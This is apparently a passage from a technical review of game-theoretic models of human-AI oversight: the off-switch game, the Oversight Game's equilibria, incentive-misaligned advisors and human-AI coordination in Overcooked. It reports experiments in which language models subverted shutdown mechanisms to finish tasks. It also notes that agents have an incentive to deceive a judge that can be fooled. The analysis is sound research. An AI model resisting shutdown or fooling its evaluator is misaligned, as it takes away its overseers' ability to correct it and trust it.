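An assistance game assumes that both players know the same probability distribution over rewards before they start. Nobody has such a distribution for human preferences in general, and the AI agent's behaviour can depend on it heavily. In the off-switch example, let p be the probability that the AI agent gives to the action being good. For p above two thirds, where acting is better than switching off, it defers only if

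e < 2(1 − p) / (2 − p).

At p = 0.8 this is the limit of one third. At 0.95 the AI agent tolerates an error rate of up to 9.5 per cent, and at 0.99 only 2 per cent. If the true probability is 0.8 and the human player errs 20 per cent of the time, an AI agent that believes 0.95 will act at once and earn 4 on average instead of the 5.6 it could have earned. Acting at once is the best choice given its belief, so more careful reasoning from the same prior won't correct it.

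A wrong prior also disrupts teaching. A human player who makes one paperclip and one staple relies on the AI agent to infer that they are nearly indifferent between the two. If the AI agent's prior rules out values of θ near one half, it cannot make that inference. A broad prior reduces this danger but also lowers performance, as it did in the off-switch simulations. AssistanceZero did well on houses it had never seen, but these came from the same collection as its training houses, which ensured that its prior was about right.

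Benavoli and colleagues rework the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which the human player's earlier choices are messages that the AI agent learns from. They criticise the 2017 analysis for modelling an irrational person as someone who minimises their own payoff (e = 1 in the example). In their version, people make random errors when two options are hard to tell apart. They prove that such a person can remain in control only if the AI agent explicitly represents its uncertainty about the person's preferences. This strengthens the case for Russell's second principle, but the proof still assumes that the prior and the amount of noise are common knowledge.

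Benavoli and colleagues also question whether there is a single θ to learn. A person may find some options incomparable, for instance because one costs less and the other is fairer. If the AI agent forces a choice, the person may choose differently on different days. An AI agent that assumes one reward will interpret this inconsistency as error and become less inclined to defer. They propose learning several utilities at once and letting people decline to choose.

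The other assumption is that the AI agent's payoff is the human player's reward. The theory makes this true by definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend it by arguing that, unlike a human employee, an artificial agent has no desires of its own, so any misalignment comes from failing to specify the reward. In Minecraft, the training program had the blueprint and could compute the correct reward. Outside a simulator, training needs a substitute for θ. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one model could play a person with a written task while another judges whether the task is done. An AI agent trained this way receives the judge's verdict as its payoff, so if the judge can be fooled, the agent again has an incentive to deceive.

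Current systems give little reason to assume that the person and the AI share one reward. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The experiments show that a helpful assistant need not have the payoff that the theory requires. They don't refute the theory, because developers had not trained those models as players in an assistance game.

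The conclusion about deferring can hold even when the two payoffs differ. Suppose that the AI agent receives the human player's payoff plus a private bonus c whenever the action goes ahead. Acting is then worth 4 + c to the AI agent, and deferring is worth 8 − 12e + c(0.8 − 0.6e), because the human player approves the action with probability 0.8 − 0.6e. If the human player never errs, the AI agent defers as long as c is below 20, which is twice what a good action is worth to the human player. This limit falls to 5 at an error rate of 20 per cent and to just over 1 at 30 per cent.

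## Two players whose incentives differ

An AI agent's payoff can differ from the human player's in ways other than a private bonus for acting. The most common difference is probably that the agent's questions take up the human's attention without lowering the agent's own payoff. A person who answers questions all afternoon gets tired and falls behind on other work. Developers and users can also want different things. A company may do best with an assistant that people rate highly and use often, while each user wants the job done. Finally, training can leave an agent with a goal that nobody intended, because a goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended one during training earns the same reward.

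A modeller could add the two payoffs to make one shared reward. In Working/Broken with the charge for attending, the sum is 45 for (ask, attend) and 40 for (act, ignore), so a team would choose (ask, attend). The human player gets 15 from that choice but would get 20 from (act, ignore). The sum lets the AI agent's gain make up for the person's loss, which is an odd way to judge a tool. With separate payoffs, the modeller can see the person's loss and check whether each player would keep to the chosen actions.

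### One reward and two views of the world

Incentives can differ even when both players agree on what is good. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) models two players who receive the same reward but disagree about the transition probabilities. Only the AI agent has the correct probabilities, so the same joint policy has a different expected value for each player. The paper proves that any two-player general-sum stochastic game can be written in this form with only a modest increase in size, so disagreement about transition probabilities can produce any conflict that different payoffs can.

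Their main application is the intervention game, in which a human player and an AI agent jointly control something such as a car. The human player can let the agent's action stand or override it, which subtracts a penalty from the shared reward. The agent commits to a policy first, and the human player then plays the best response according to their own beliefs.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car has three lanes and an accident costs 100. The driver thinks accidents are ten times as likely as they are:

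| Lane | Benefit | True accident risk | True value | Value in the driver's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1% | 9 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.3% | 7.7 | 5 |
| Slow | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 |

Suppose overriding the AI agent reduces the payoff by 2. If the agent picks the fast lane, the driver takes over and moves to the slow lane, for a total of 4. If it picks the middle lane, the driver would still prefer the slow lane, but expects 5 from staying and only 4 from overriding. The driver therefore doesn't intervene, and both get 7.7. An agent that ignores the driver's beliefs picks the fast lane and ends up with 4, which is worse than the 6 it would get by adopting those beliefs and driving slowly from the start.

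Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a multilane highway and of a task that combines finding food with maintaining a shelter. AI agents that planned around the human player's mistaken beliefs did considerably better than agents that assumed shared beliefs. When the penalty for overriding was small, agents that assumed shared beliefs also did worse than agents that followed the human player's model. Results approached the joint optimum as the penalty grew. In the example, a driver who faced a penalty of more than 6 for overriding would leave the car in the fast lane.

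That last result depends on the AI agent having the correct accident figures. If the driver had them instead, discouraging overrides would remove a useful safeguard. The paper also bounds the loss from ignoring the disagreement at twice the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities, divided by (1 − γ)². With rewards between 0 and 1 and the simulations' discount factor of γ = 0.95, the bound is 800 times the gap. Since no policy's total reward can exceed 20, the bound is informative only for gaps below 0.025.

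### Accurate advice that is worth nothing

An AI agent that only gives advice can also have a different payoff from its user. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models such an agent as a consultant that the user talks to before deciding what to do. The user's payoff depends on the decision, but the agent's depends only on the conversation and the true state of the world, because a chatbot rarely gets information about what happened afterwards. Developers typically optimise the agent for correctness, relevance and apparent helpfulness, which seem like things a user would want.

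In the paper's numerical example, a user can buy a safe product worth 0 or a risky one with two hidden features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The risky product is worth 2 if both features are good and −1 otherwise. The AI agent knows both features and may truthfully reveal one. Its payoff is how much that fact, taken at face value, raises the user's expected payoff. If the agent reveals a bad feature, the user chooses the safe product and the agent earns 0. Revealing a good feature raises the risky product's expected value to 0.5 and earns the agent 0.5, so the agent reveals a good feature whenever there is one.

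A user who understands this incentive learns only that the features are not both bad. Two of the three remaining cases are worth −1 and one is worth 2, for an average of 0. The user therefore gains nothing from the advice, even though it is true and the user reasons perfectly.

The problem comes from the agent's incentives, not from the limit of one fact. An agent with the user's payoff would reveal a bad feature whenever there was one, so the user would buy the risky product only when both features were good and would gain 0.5 on average. Even an agent that always revealed the first feature would give the user an average gain of 0.25. Immorlica and colleagues suggest waiting until users have acted before asking how satisfied they are, which would avoid this particular distortion.

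Users may also respond by misstating what they want. In another of their examples, an AI agent that writes emails has a built-in penalty for humour. A user who slightly prefers a funny email to a professional one has to claim a strong preference to get it. But the agent may also be able to write an email that is professional and fairly funny, which this user would like best. A user who doesn't know about that option exaggerates their preference and misses it.

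### Paying for results

Committing first does not always protect a player whose partner wants something else. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, give a one-step game in which each player chooses A or B. The first number in each cell is the human player's payoff and the second is the AI agent's:

| | AI agent chooses A | AI agent chooses B |
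|---|---|---|
| Human player chooses A | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Human player chooses B | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

The AI agent does better with B whatever the human player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is (B, B), where the human player gets 1. Committing to A would lower that to 0, because the agent would still choose B. But if the human player commits to A and pays the agent 1 for also choosing A, the agent gets 2 from either choice and is just willing to choose A. The human player keeps 2 after the payment.

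Economists study cases in which one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work but sees only the result and not the effort behind it, and so can pay only for results. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) places a problem of this kind in every state of a Markov decision process. At each step the principal offers a contract, which lists a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the contract and picks an action. The outcome then determines the payment and the probabilities of the next state, so this is a stochastic game in which the players move in turn.

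The numbers in their example can describe an AI agent that works for a person. Careful work costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9. Careless work costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.1. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the human player. Without a contract the agent is careless, and the human player gets about 0.16. A payment b for success makes careful work worthwhile if

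0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b,

which gives b = 1. The human player then nets 0.5 and the agent 0.1. If the human player could see the effort and pay for it directly, 0.8 would be enough and the human player would net 0.6, so not being able to see it costs 0.1.

The human player might want to make threats when the game lasts several steps. Suppose the same job comes up twice, without discounting, and the human player announces that it will offer no contract in the second round if the first attempt fails. The AI agent now has more to lose, so a first payment of 0.9 is enough, and the human player's expected total rises from 1 to about 1.06. But after a failure, the human player would rather offer the usual contract, which is worth 0.5 to it, than offer no contract, which is worth 0.16. Ivanov and colleagues exclude such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's policy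 is a best response from every point of the game onward. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which presents a closely related model and dates from the same month, has the principal commit to a whole contract policy at the start. This commitment would make the threat effective if the state records the failure.

To find the equilibrium, Ivanov and colleagues alternate between computing the agent's best response to the current contracts and computing the best contracts against those responses. In a game of T steps, this takes at most T + 1 rounds. They also extended the method to two learning agents who collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid. Coins of an agent's own colour are worth five times as much to it as the other agent's coins, so both do well if each leaves the other's coins alone. An outside principal learned to pay them to do this. A hand-written payment rule with the same total subsidy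 led to a significantly lower combined reward for the two agents. Both agents were programs, so the experiment is only weak evidence about people.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent can be paid at all. Immorlica and colleagues assume that money can't motivate an agent and that its incentives come from how it was built. Ivanov and colleagues add the payment to the agent's reward. This makes sense while someone is training the agent, or if it already pursues a budget on behalf of its owner, but a user can't change a finished chatbot's reward by promising it money.

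### Deferring to a person who can also look away

Contracts change the AI agent's payoff so that it does what the principal wants. Overman and Bayati instead look for payoffs under which the agent can safely decide for itself when to defer. In their Oversight Game, the human player can correct an action only if the agent asks and the human player oversees at the same step. If the human player always oversees and can only approve or shut down, a single decision of this kind is the off-switch game. The reason for deferring is different, though. In the off-switch game the agent defers because it is uncertain what the person wants, and here it defers because its own reward makes asking pay. (Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, with private information on both sides, comes up later.)

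The first theorem assumes a Markov potential game, so each player's value is the shared potential Φ plus a private term U set by the other player's policy:

Vᴬ = Φ(πᴴ, πᴬ) + Uᴬ(πᴴ),
Vᴴ = Φ(πᴴ, πᴬ) + Uᴴ(πᴬ).

Overman and Bayati also assume that the human player's private term Uᴴ does not fall when the AI agent switches from ask to play in some state. This ask-burden assumption means that being asked is not a benefit in itself. It could fail for a trainee doctor who learns something from every question the agent asks.

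By Theorem 1, if such a switch does not lower the AI agent's value, it does not lower the human player's either. To prove this, let Δ denote the change that the switch causes while the human player's policy stays fixed. Uᴬ depends only on the human player's policy, so it does not change, and ΔVᴬ = ΔΦ. For the human player, ΔVᴴ = ΔΦ + ΔUᴴ. If ΔVᴬ ≥ 0, then ΔΦ ≥ 0. Since ΔUᴴ ≥ 0 by assumption, it follows that ΔVᴴ ≥ 0.

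Subtracting one equation from the other gives ΔUᴴ = ΔVᴴ − ΔVᴬ. The ask-burden assumption therefore means that the human player gains at least as much as the AI agent whenever the agent stops asking. This assumption already contains most of the theorem's conclusion. Overman and Bayati present their conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, and the theorem is more useful read that way than as a prediction about existing agents.

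The easiest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward, which makes both private terms zero. Overman and Bayati also give an example with separate rewards, in which the only correction is a shutdown worth 0 to both players, and being asked lowers only the human player's reward. They assume that the value of going ahead is at least as high for the human player (v_H) as for the AI agent (v_A).

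This example does not generally have a potential. In a single decision, the players can start from (play, trust) and move in turn. The agent switches to ask and gains nothing, since the action still goes ahead. The human player switches to oversee and loses v_H. The agent returns to play and gains v_A, and the human player returns to trust at no gain or loss. The gains around this loop sum to v_A − v_H, which must be zero for a potential to exist. The conclusion of Theorem 1 still holds. If the human player oversees with probability q and c is the cost of being asked, switching to play changes the agent's value by q·v_A and the human player's by q·v_H + c. If the first change is not negative, neither is the second, because v_H is assumed to be at least v_A. But this assumption excludes the most worrying agent, one that wants to go ahead more than the person wants it to.

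### The safe equilibrium

Overman and Bayati use a shared reward for their stronger results and their main experiments. At every step, both players lose λ if an unsafe action goes ahead, a small amount if the AI agent asks, and another small amount if the human player oversees. The reward does not include the agent's original task, so a designer only has to specify which actions are unsafe and how much to penalize asking and overseeing.

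A joint policy is safe if it never leads to an unsafe action from the starting state. If safe joint policies exist, one with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium among them (Theorem 2), meaning that neither player can improve on it alone by a change that keeps the joint policy safe. This is because safe policies never incur the penalty, so the shared value is just minus the oversight cost, and no safe policy has a lower cost.

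Theorem 3 limits the total loss on the original task to ε / (1 − γ) if each correction reduces performance on that task by at most ε compared with carrying on as before. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the limit is 100ε. Where oversight means shutting down, this bound is useful only if shutting down is almost as good for the task as continuing.

When the players have slightly different rewards, a weaker version of Theorem 1 survives. Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ in size. Discounting limits the private part of a player's value to κ / (1 − γ). Passing from the agent's change in value to the shared change, and from there to the human player's, uses that limit four times, twice for each player. If the AI agent does not lose by switching from ask to play, the human player can therefore lose at most

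4κ / (1 − γ).

With κ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the values in one of Overman and Bayati's own gridworld runs, the bound comes to 200. In that run, the penalty for asking (0.05) applied only to the AI agent, and the penalty for overseeing (0.5) only to the human player. An unsafe move carried a penalty of 50, so the bound allows a loss equal to four unsafe moves. A tighter calculation from the two actual penalties gives 55, still more than the penalty for one unsafe move. The players nevertheless learned to avoid every unsafe move, which the bound is too loose to explain. The agent asked at about 40 per cent of steps, and the human player oversaw at about 32 per cent.

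### An unsafe equilibrium

With a shared reward, the game also has an equilibrium in which the AI agent always plays, the human player always trusts, and nobody prevents any harm. If only the agent switches to asking, the human player still trusts, so the same actions go ahead and the questions lower the shared reward. If only the human player switches to overseeing, the agent still plays, so the oversight lowers the reward without changing what happens. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone from any state, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium and also a Markov perfect one.

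The size of the penalty makes no difference. Every change that one player can make leaves the same unsafe actions in place, so λ appears equally on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. For a single unsafe step with the gridworld costs, 50 for harm and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, both players receive:

| | Human player trusts | Human player oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
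| AI agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The bottom right cell is far better than the top left one, but both players must move to reach it. Raising the penalty to 5 million would make the top left cell worse without giving either player a reason to leave it.

Overman and Bayati's appendices do not rule this equilibrium out. Theorem 2, proved in full in Appendix A.5, compares safe policies only with other safe policies. The pair (always play, always trust) is not safe if the underlying agent ever proposes something dangerous. Appendix A.6 drops the restriction to safe policies and shows that a large enough penalty makes every joint policy with the highest shared value safe. The penalty must exceed the combined cost of asking and overseeing divided by (1 − γ)η, where η is a minimum probability of harm under any unsafe joint policy. With the gridworld numbers, a penalty of 50 is enough if η is above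 0.4. But this result covers only joint policies with the highest shared value, and players can be stuck in a worse equilibrium.

The condition on η is also strict. In a task that ends after a few steps, an agent that plays very rarely at a dangerous step causes harm very rarely, so no single minimum can cover every policy that randomises. A single minimum can cover all the deterministic policies because there are finitely many of them.

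Theorem 1 does not help either. Suppose the human player always trusts and the AI agent always asks. Each time the agent switches a state from ask to play, both players avoid the penalty for a question. Every switch satisfies the theorem, and the switches end at (always play, always trust). The human player's value rises with each switch because the questions were achieving nothing. The theorem compares two of the agent's policies while the human player's behaviour stays fixed, so it does not address the problem here, which is that the human player always trusts.

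Learning can still avoid the trap, depending on where it starts. In the single step above, let the human player oversee with probability q. Asking costs 0.1 and prevents a loss of 50 with probability q, so it pays if

50q > 0.1,

that is, if q is above 0.1/50, or 0.2 per cent. The same threshold applies to the human player's decision to oversee. Players who start at even odds are far above it. Asking gains the AI agent 0.5 × 50 − 0.1 = 24.9 on average, and the human player gains as much by overseeing. As each learns to do more of one, the other's gain from joining in grows, so both move towards (ask, oversee). Players drift to the unsafe equilibrium only if they start close to it.

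The human player can also solve the problem by committing to a rate of oversight, because the AI agent responds to how often the human player looks. If the human player promised to oversee one step in a hundred, chosen at random, it would be worthwhile for the agent to ask at every dangerous step. Once the agent asks at those steps, the human player gains by overseeing all of them.

The threshold is low here only because the penalty for harm is 500 times the penalty for a question. When the two penalties are closer, the human player has to look more often.

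### A gridworld and 144 tool-use tasks

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10 × 12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, froze its policy, and then put lava across the paths in three places, all of which the frozen agent would walk through. When the AI player asked and the human player oversaw, the program replaced the proposed step with a random one that avoided lava, so the simulated overseer could recognise lava but not the route to the goal. Each player learned separately from the shared reward and began by intervening about half the time. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training rounds, and both intervention rates settled at 28.2 per cent.

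The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which an AI assistant with access to email, files or payments receives incomplete instructions. In one, a user asks the assistant to let everyone invited to tonight's party through a smart lock, without saying which emails count as invitations or when access should end. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, converted each scenario into a small decision process and estimated the risks. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3.

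In the party scenario, always acting alone is worth −32 because strangers may get in or guests may keep their access. Having every step overseen is worth about −18 because oversight takes attention. Overseeing only the two doubtful decisions is best. Overman and Bayati put its value at about 21, but subtracting 6 for each overseen decision, as they do when every step is overseen, lowers it to between 10.5 and 12.6.

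The language model Qwen3-30B played both the human overseer and the AI agent, so no people took part in the experiment. Each player had its own small set of trainable weights on top of the shared ones. Overman and Bayati trained the pair on 114 scenarios and tested it on the other 30. Over ten runs, the average test reward rose from around −20 to 8.4. By the end of training, the AI agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones in the test scenarios. The overseer oversaw 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones.

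The experiment did not test the unsafe equilibrium, because both players already intervened at about 85 per cent of risky steps when training began. Their prompts told them to ask or oversee when an action was risky or unclear. For the decision about when the guests' access should end, the expected harm is 0.75 × 40 = 30 and a question carries a penalty of 3, so asking is the better choice when the chance of oversight is above roughly 10 per cent. A busy person who approves most requests without reading them could well oversee less often than that.

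Using one model for both players probably also made coordination easier. The players started with the same knowledge and nearly the same instructions, so they were likely to find the same steps risky. A person and an AI agent may disagree about which steps are risky. If they do, the agent asks when the person is not looking, the person looks when the agent has not asked, and each has less reason to keep putting effort into attention.

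## The person as a partner to predict, not a player in equilibrium

The safe equilibrium of the Oversight Game protects people only if the human player follows their equilibrium strategy. An AI agent that predicts what the person will do and plays a best response to that prediction does not require the person to follow that strategy.

### Why mistakes matter more between partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, start by asking why self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, works against people. Programs that learned Go and StarCraft largely this way have beaten human experts without playing against people in training, although people play quite differently from the copies.

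They attribute this to the games being competitive. In a zero-sum game, an optimal policy guards against the opponent's best play, so a human mistake can only help the program. In their example, the program picks a branch where it expects a payoff of 3, but it gets 7 because the human errs. In a common-payoff game, the program picks the branch with the best joint outcome, worth 8, and relies on the human to make the right move. When the human errs, both get 1, the worst outcome available.

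Working/Broken has the same property. If the human player wanted the AI agent to receive as little as possible, the game would be zero-sum, and the agent's optimal policy would be to ask with a probability of about 0.415 whenever the job is Working. This policy is worth about 9.9 whatever the human player does. Always asking, which is the agent's half of the team optimum, is worth 0 if the human player always ignores.

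With a cooperative partner, the cautious policy would still earn the agent only 9.9, because it makes all the partner's choices irrelevant, including the helpful ones. A best response to a correct prediction can earn up to 30, and it never earns less than the cautious policy, which is always an option. Predicting the person is therefore clearly better than playing cautiously or simply assuming that the person will play an equilibrium, as long as the prediction is good. An agent that wrongly predicts "always attends" can end up with 0.

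### Folding a human model into the environment

The construction has three steps. The modeller first fixes a human model π̂ᴴ(h | s), which gives the probability of each human action h in each state s. The next step averages over those actions to get a reward and transition probabilities that depend only on what the AI agent does:

R̂(s, a) = Σ π̂ᴴ(h | s) Rᴬ(s, h, a),
P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ π̂ᴴ(h | s) P(s′ | s, h, a),
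where both sums are over h.

This leaves an ordinary MDP with the AI agent as its only decision-maker, and any standard method can solve it.

Take a human player who attends half the time. In Working, asking now has an average reward of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Half of the time the choices don't match, and half of those mismatches break the job, so the next state is Working with probability 0.75 and Broken with probability 0.25. If the agent always asks, the value V of Working satisfies

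V = 1.5 + 0.9 × (0.75V + 0.25 × 0.9V),

which gives the value of about 12.2 quoted earlier, compared with 8.2 for acting.

This calculation doesn't use the human player's payoff, so the modeller doesn't have to know whether the person chooses well or which of several equilibria they have in mind. The human model is also easy to test, because anyone can compare its predictions with what people did.

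### Overcooked, with and without human data

Carroll and colleagues tried this in a simplified version of Overcooked that has since become the field's standard test. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, then plate and deliver the soup for a shared reward of 20. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. They trained a human model on half of the recordings by behaviour cloning, which learns to predict a person's next action from the current situation. They trained a second model, the proxy, on the other half to stand in for an unfamiliar person in simulated tests.

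Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. Paired with the proxy, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people, while an agent trained with the human model did much better. The proxy's mistakes don't fully explain the gap, because an agent trained with the proxy itself faced the same mistakes and still clearly outscored the self-play agents.

Sixty people then each played with one of three agents, which had trained by self-play, in a small population of agents that trained together, or with the human model. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01), though its lead was smaller than in simulation. It did worse in two kitchens where the human model predicted people badly. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, including many in which people mainly watched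 the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

Self-play agents often failed in simple ways. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on everyone walking in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and would wait for soup from it while the person was filling the other.

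Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation for their result, though they thought it unlikely. A human model behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so it exposes the agent to more kinds of situation, and the benefit might come from this variety. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that variety alone can be enough.

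Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), trains 32 agents separately by self-play. Because each starts from different random settings, they may arrive at different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right. The method keeps three frozen versions of each: untrained, half as good as the finished agent, and finished. This gives 96 partners of varying skill. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole pool D, which means choosing πᴬ to maximise

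E[ V(πᴴ, πᴬ) ], with πᴴ drawn at random from D.

The partners never change during this stage, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Experience with incompetent partners seems to have been the most useful part of FCP's training. With a simulated human partner, FCP teams delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the untrained and half-trained partners were left out of training. The number of training partners mattered less. Teams delivered 8.4 soups with 4 training partners, 10.2 with 16, and 10.8 with 128, hardly more than with 32.

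In the trial with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. FCP teams delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained on a human model (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Participants also preferred FCP, though only narrowly over the agent trained on a human model (p = 0.047). That agent might have been stronger with more data, since Strouse and colleagues had 12,000 steps of human play per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the 2019 study.

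Partners in a self-play pool differ in habits and skill, but they all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of a preference that such a pool can miss. A person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes for a tomato soup, but the FCP agent still adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The paper's remedy is to add partners with such preferences to the pool, even if the preferences lower the score.

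Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead trained partners to differ more in their habits. In a trial with 25 people, only teams with their agent scored higher in the ring-shaped kitchen than the average participants reached there with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### When the partner's strategy is hidden

An agent trained with a pool of partners does not know which one it has met. The partner's strategy is then a hidden part of the state, so the agent faces a POMDP and can update its beliefs about that strategy as it watches the partner act.

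An agent can do better by learning which partner it has than by predicting an average one. Suppose the human player in Working/Broken either always attends or always ignores, with equal probability. An agent that predicts "attends half the time" and never revises this will always ask. It gets 30 from one partner and 0 from the other, or 15 on average. An agent that watches its partner should also ask at the first step, after which it knows which partner it has. If the human player attends, the agent keeps asking and gets 30 in total. If not, it switches to acting and gets 17.1 in total because of the one mismatch. The average is 23.55, close to the 25 it would get if it knew from the start.

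In this example, the agent sees what the human player does whichever action it picks, so it gives up no reward to learn. When an action affects what the agent can learn, a best response to its beliefs also depends on the value of that information.

Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, work this out for a job made up of several subtasks. The agent sees where the person goes but not what they intend. If p(j) is the probability that the person is heading for subtask j, then after the person moves from s to s′ the new probability is

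p′(j) ∝ p(j) Σ P(s′ | s, h) πᴴ(h | s, j), summed over human actions h.

The human model πᴴ takes the best action for subtask j with some probability and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. With five possible actions and 80 per cent of choices deliberate, the best action has a probability of 0.84 and each of the others 0.04. If two subtasks start out equally likely, observing one action that is best only for the first raises the first subtask's probability to about 95 per cent.

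Lin and colleagues show that the positions, the list of finished subtasks and these probabilities together contain everything the agent needs from the past, and can therefore serve as the state of an MDP. Because there are infinitely many such states, the researchers approximate the best policy with deep reinforcement learning. They test the method in numerical experiments. The human model chooses routes as if the person were working alone, so in the model the agent can influence the person only by finishing subtasks. This limitation becomes important with real people.

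A person may also change strategy halfway through. Ordinary updating can adapt too slowly because it can leave the AI too certain of the person's type. Suppose one type of partner attends to questions 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and the two start out equally likely. After the person has attended five times in a row, the odds in favour of the first type are 59,049 to 1. If the person then starts ignoring questions, it takes six ignored questions before the second type looks more likely.

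*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) handles this with an algorithm called fixed share, which moves a small part of the probability back to all the strategies equally after each update. If that part is 10 per cent, two ignored questions are enough in the example. To learn the strategies, the method first compresses recordings of play between programs with a neural network and groups similar recordings. It then trains an agent to respond to each group. In an online study with people, the agent outperformed earlier methods at a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time pressure.

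### Recent trials with people

Systems now often combine a pool of training partners with prediction of the partner's behaviour. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, also vary the kitchen. Almost all earlier agents played with new people in kitchens they knew from training, but a household robot would have to work in unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues trained partners by self-play across thousands of computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move.

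Seventy-three people played a 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order, in two kitchens that the new agent had never seen. Four of its five rivals, including FCP, had trained in those kitchens. The new agent's teams still scored significantly higher than those of every rival, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

The predictions seem to help because they make the agent represent how skilled its partner is. The researchers could read a simulated partner's level of training from the agent's internal state, and did so more accurately as the game went on. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained and likely to fill it. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that the team would finish at least one soup. For real people, the estimate of skill only loosely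 matched the experience they reported. Zhang and colleagues also note that the agent represents broad skill, not what a particular person intends.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also trains its agent with varied, imperfect partners, and the agent performed well in one-minute games with 40 people. Scores with people were generally lower than scores with other programs, which the paper attributes to differences in participants' experience with the game. Simulated partners are useful for choosing between methods, but scores with them can overstate how well an agent will do with people.

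### A person who learns the payoffs while playing

In the intervention game, the driver's mistaken beliefs about accidents never changed. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studies a person whose beliefs improve with experience. The AI agent, a robot arm, plans for that improvement.

The two clear a table together over several rounds, and both receive one point for each object that ends up in a bin. The person puts away cups while the robot picks up bottles. The robot knows two things that the person doesn't: its arm will knock a bin off the table unless someone moves the bin, and it can't lift the far bottle while there is water in it. The payoffs are:

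| AI agent's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves bin | Person also moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot moves first in each round, and the person plays a best response given what they currently believe. At the start, they see no reason to do more than clear the cups. After the robot tries an action and the person sees the result, the person learns the payoffs in that row with probability α, but learns nothing about the other rows. The researchers set α at 0.9.

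Over three rounds, the best plan is to attempt both bottles every time, although the first attempt is bound to fail. The expected total is

0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.99 × 4 = 7.56,

where 0.99 is the chance that the person has learned after two attempts. Always picking up only the nearest bottle gives 6.78, and staying idle gives 6. If there were only two rounds, attempting both bottles would give 3.6 and staying idle 4, so the lesson would not pay for itself. With three rounds it pays as long as α is above about 0.63.

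The researchers compared this plan with one from an earlier model, in which a person who learns anything learns about the whole table. Under that model, the robot should start with the nearest bottle, since this gives up less reward and is assumed to teach just as much. The model's expected total reward is then 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But if people learn only about the action they saw, the true figure is 4.6, because the person doesn't learn about the heavy bottle until the second round.

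Sixty people took part, divided between the two plans. In half the sessions, the robot also received data after each round on whether the person had learned. Teams using the new plan earned 52 per cent more when the robot had this information and 42 per cent more when it did not. Without it, 73 per cent of people with the new plan had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, fewer than the assumed 90 per cent, and all had by the third. The experiment supports modelling in detail what people learn, but it did not include a robot programmed as if people never learn.

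Computing the plan can take a long time. From the robot's point of view, each of its m actions is untried, tried with an unknown effect on the person, or known to the person, which gives 3ᵐ possible states. With 20 actions, that is about 3.5 billion. If the robot can observe whether the person has learned, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rounds. This is because once the person understands the best response to some action, the optimal policy is to repeat the best action they understand until the end.

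### When the agent changes the person it predicts

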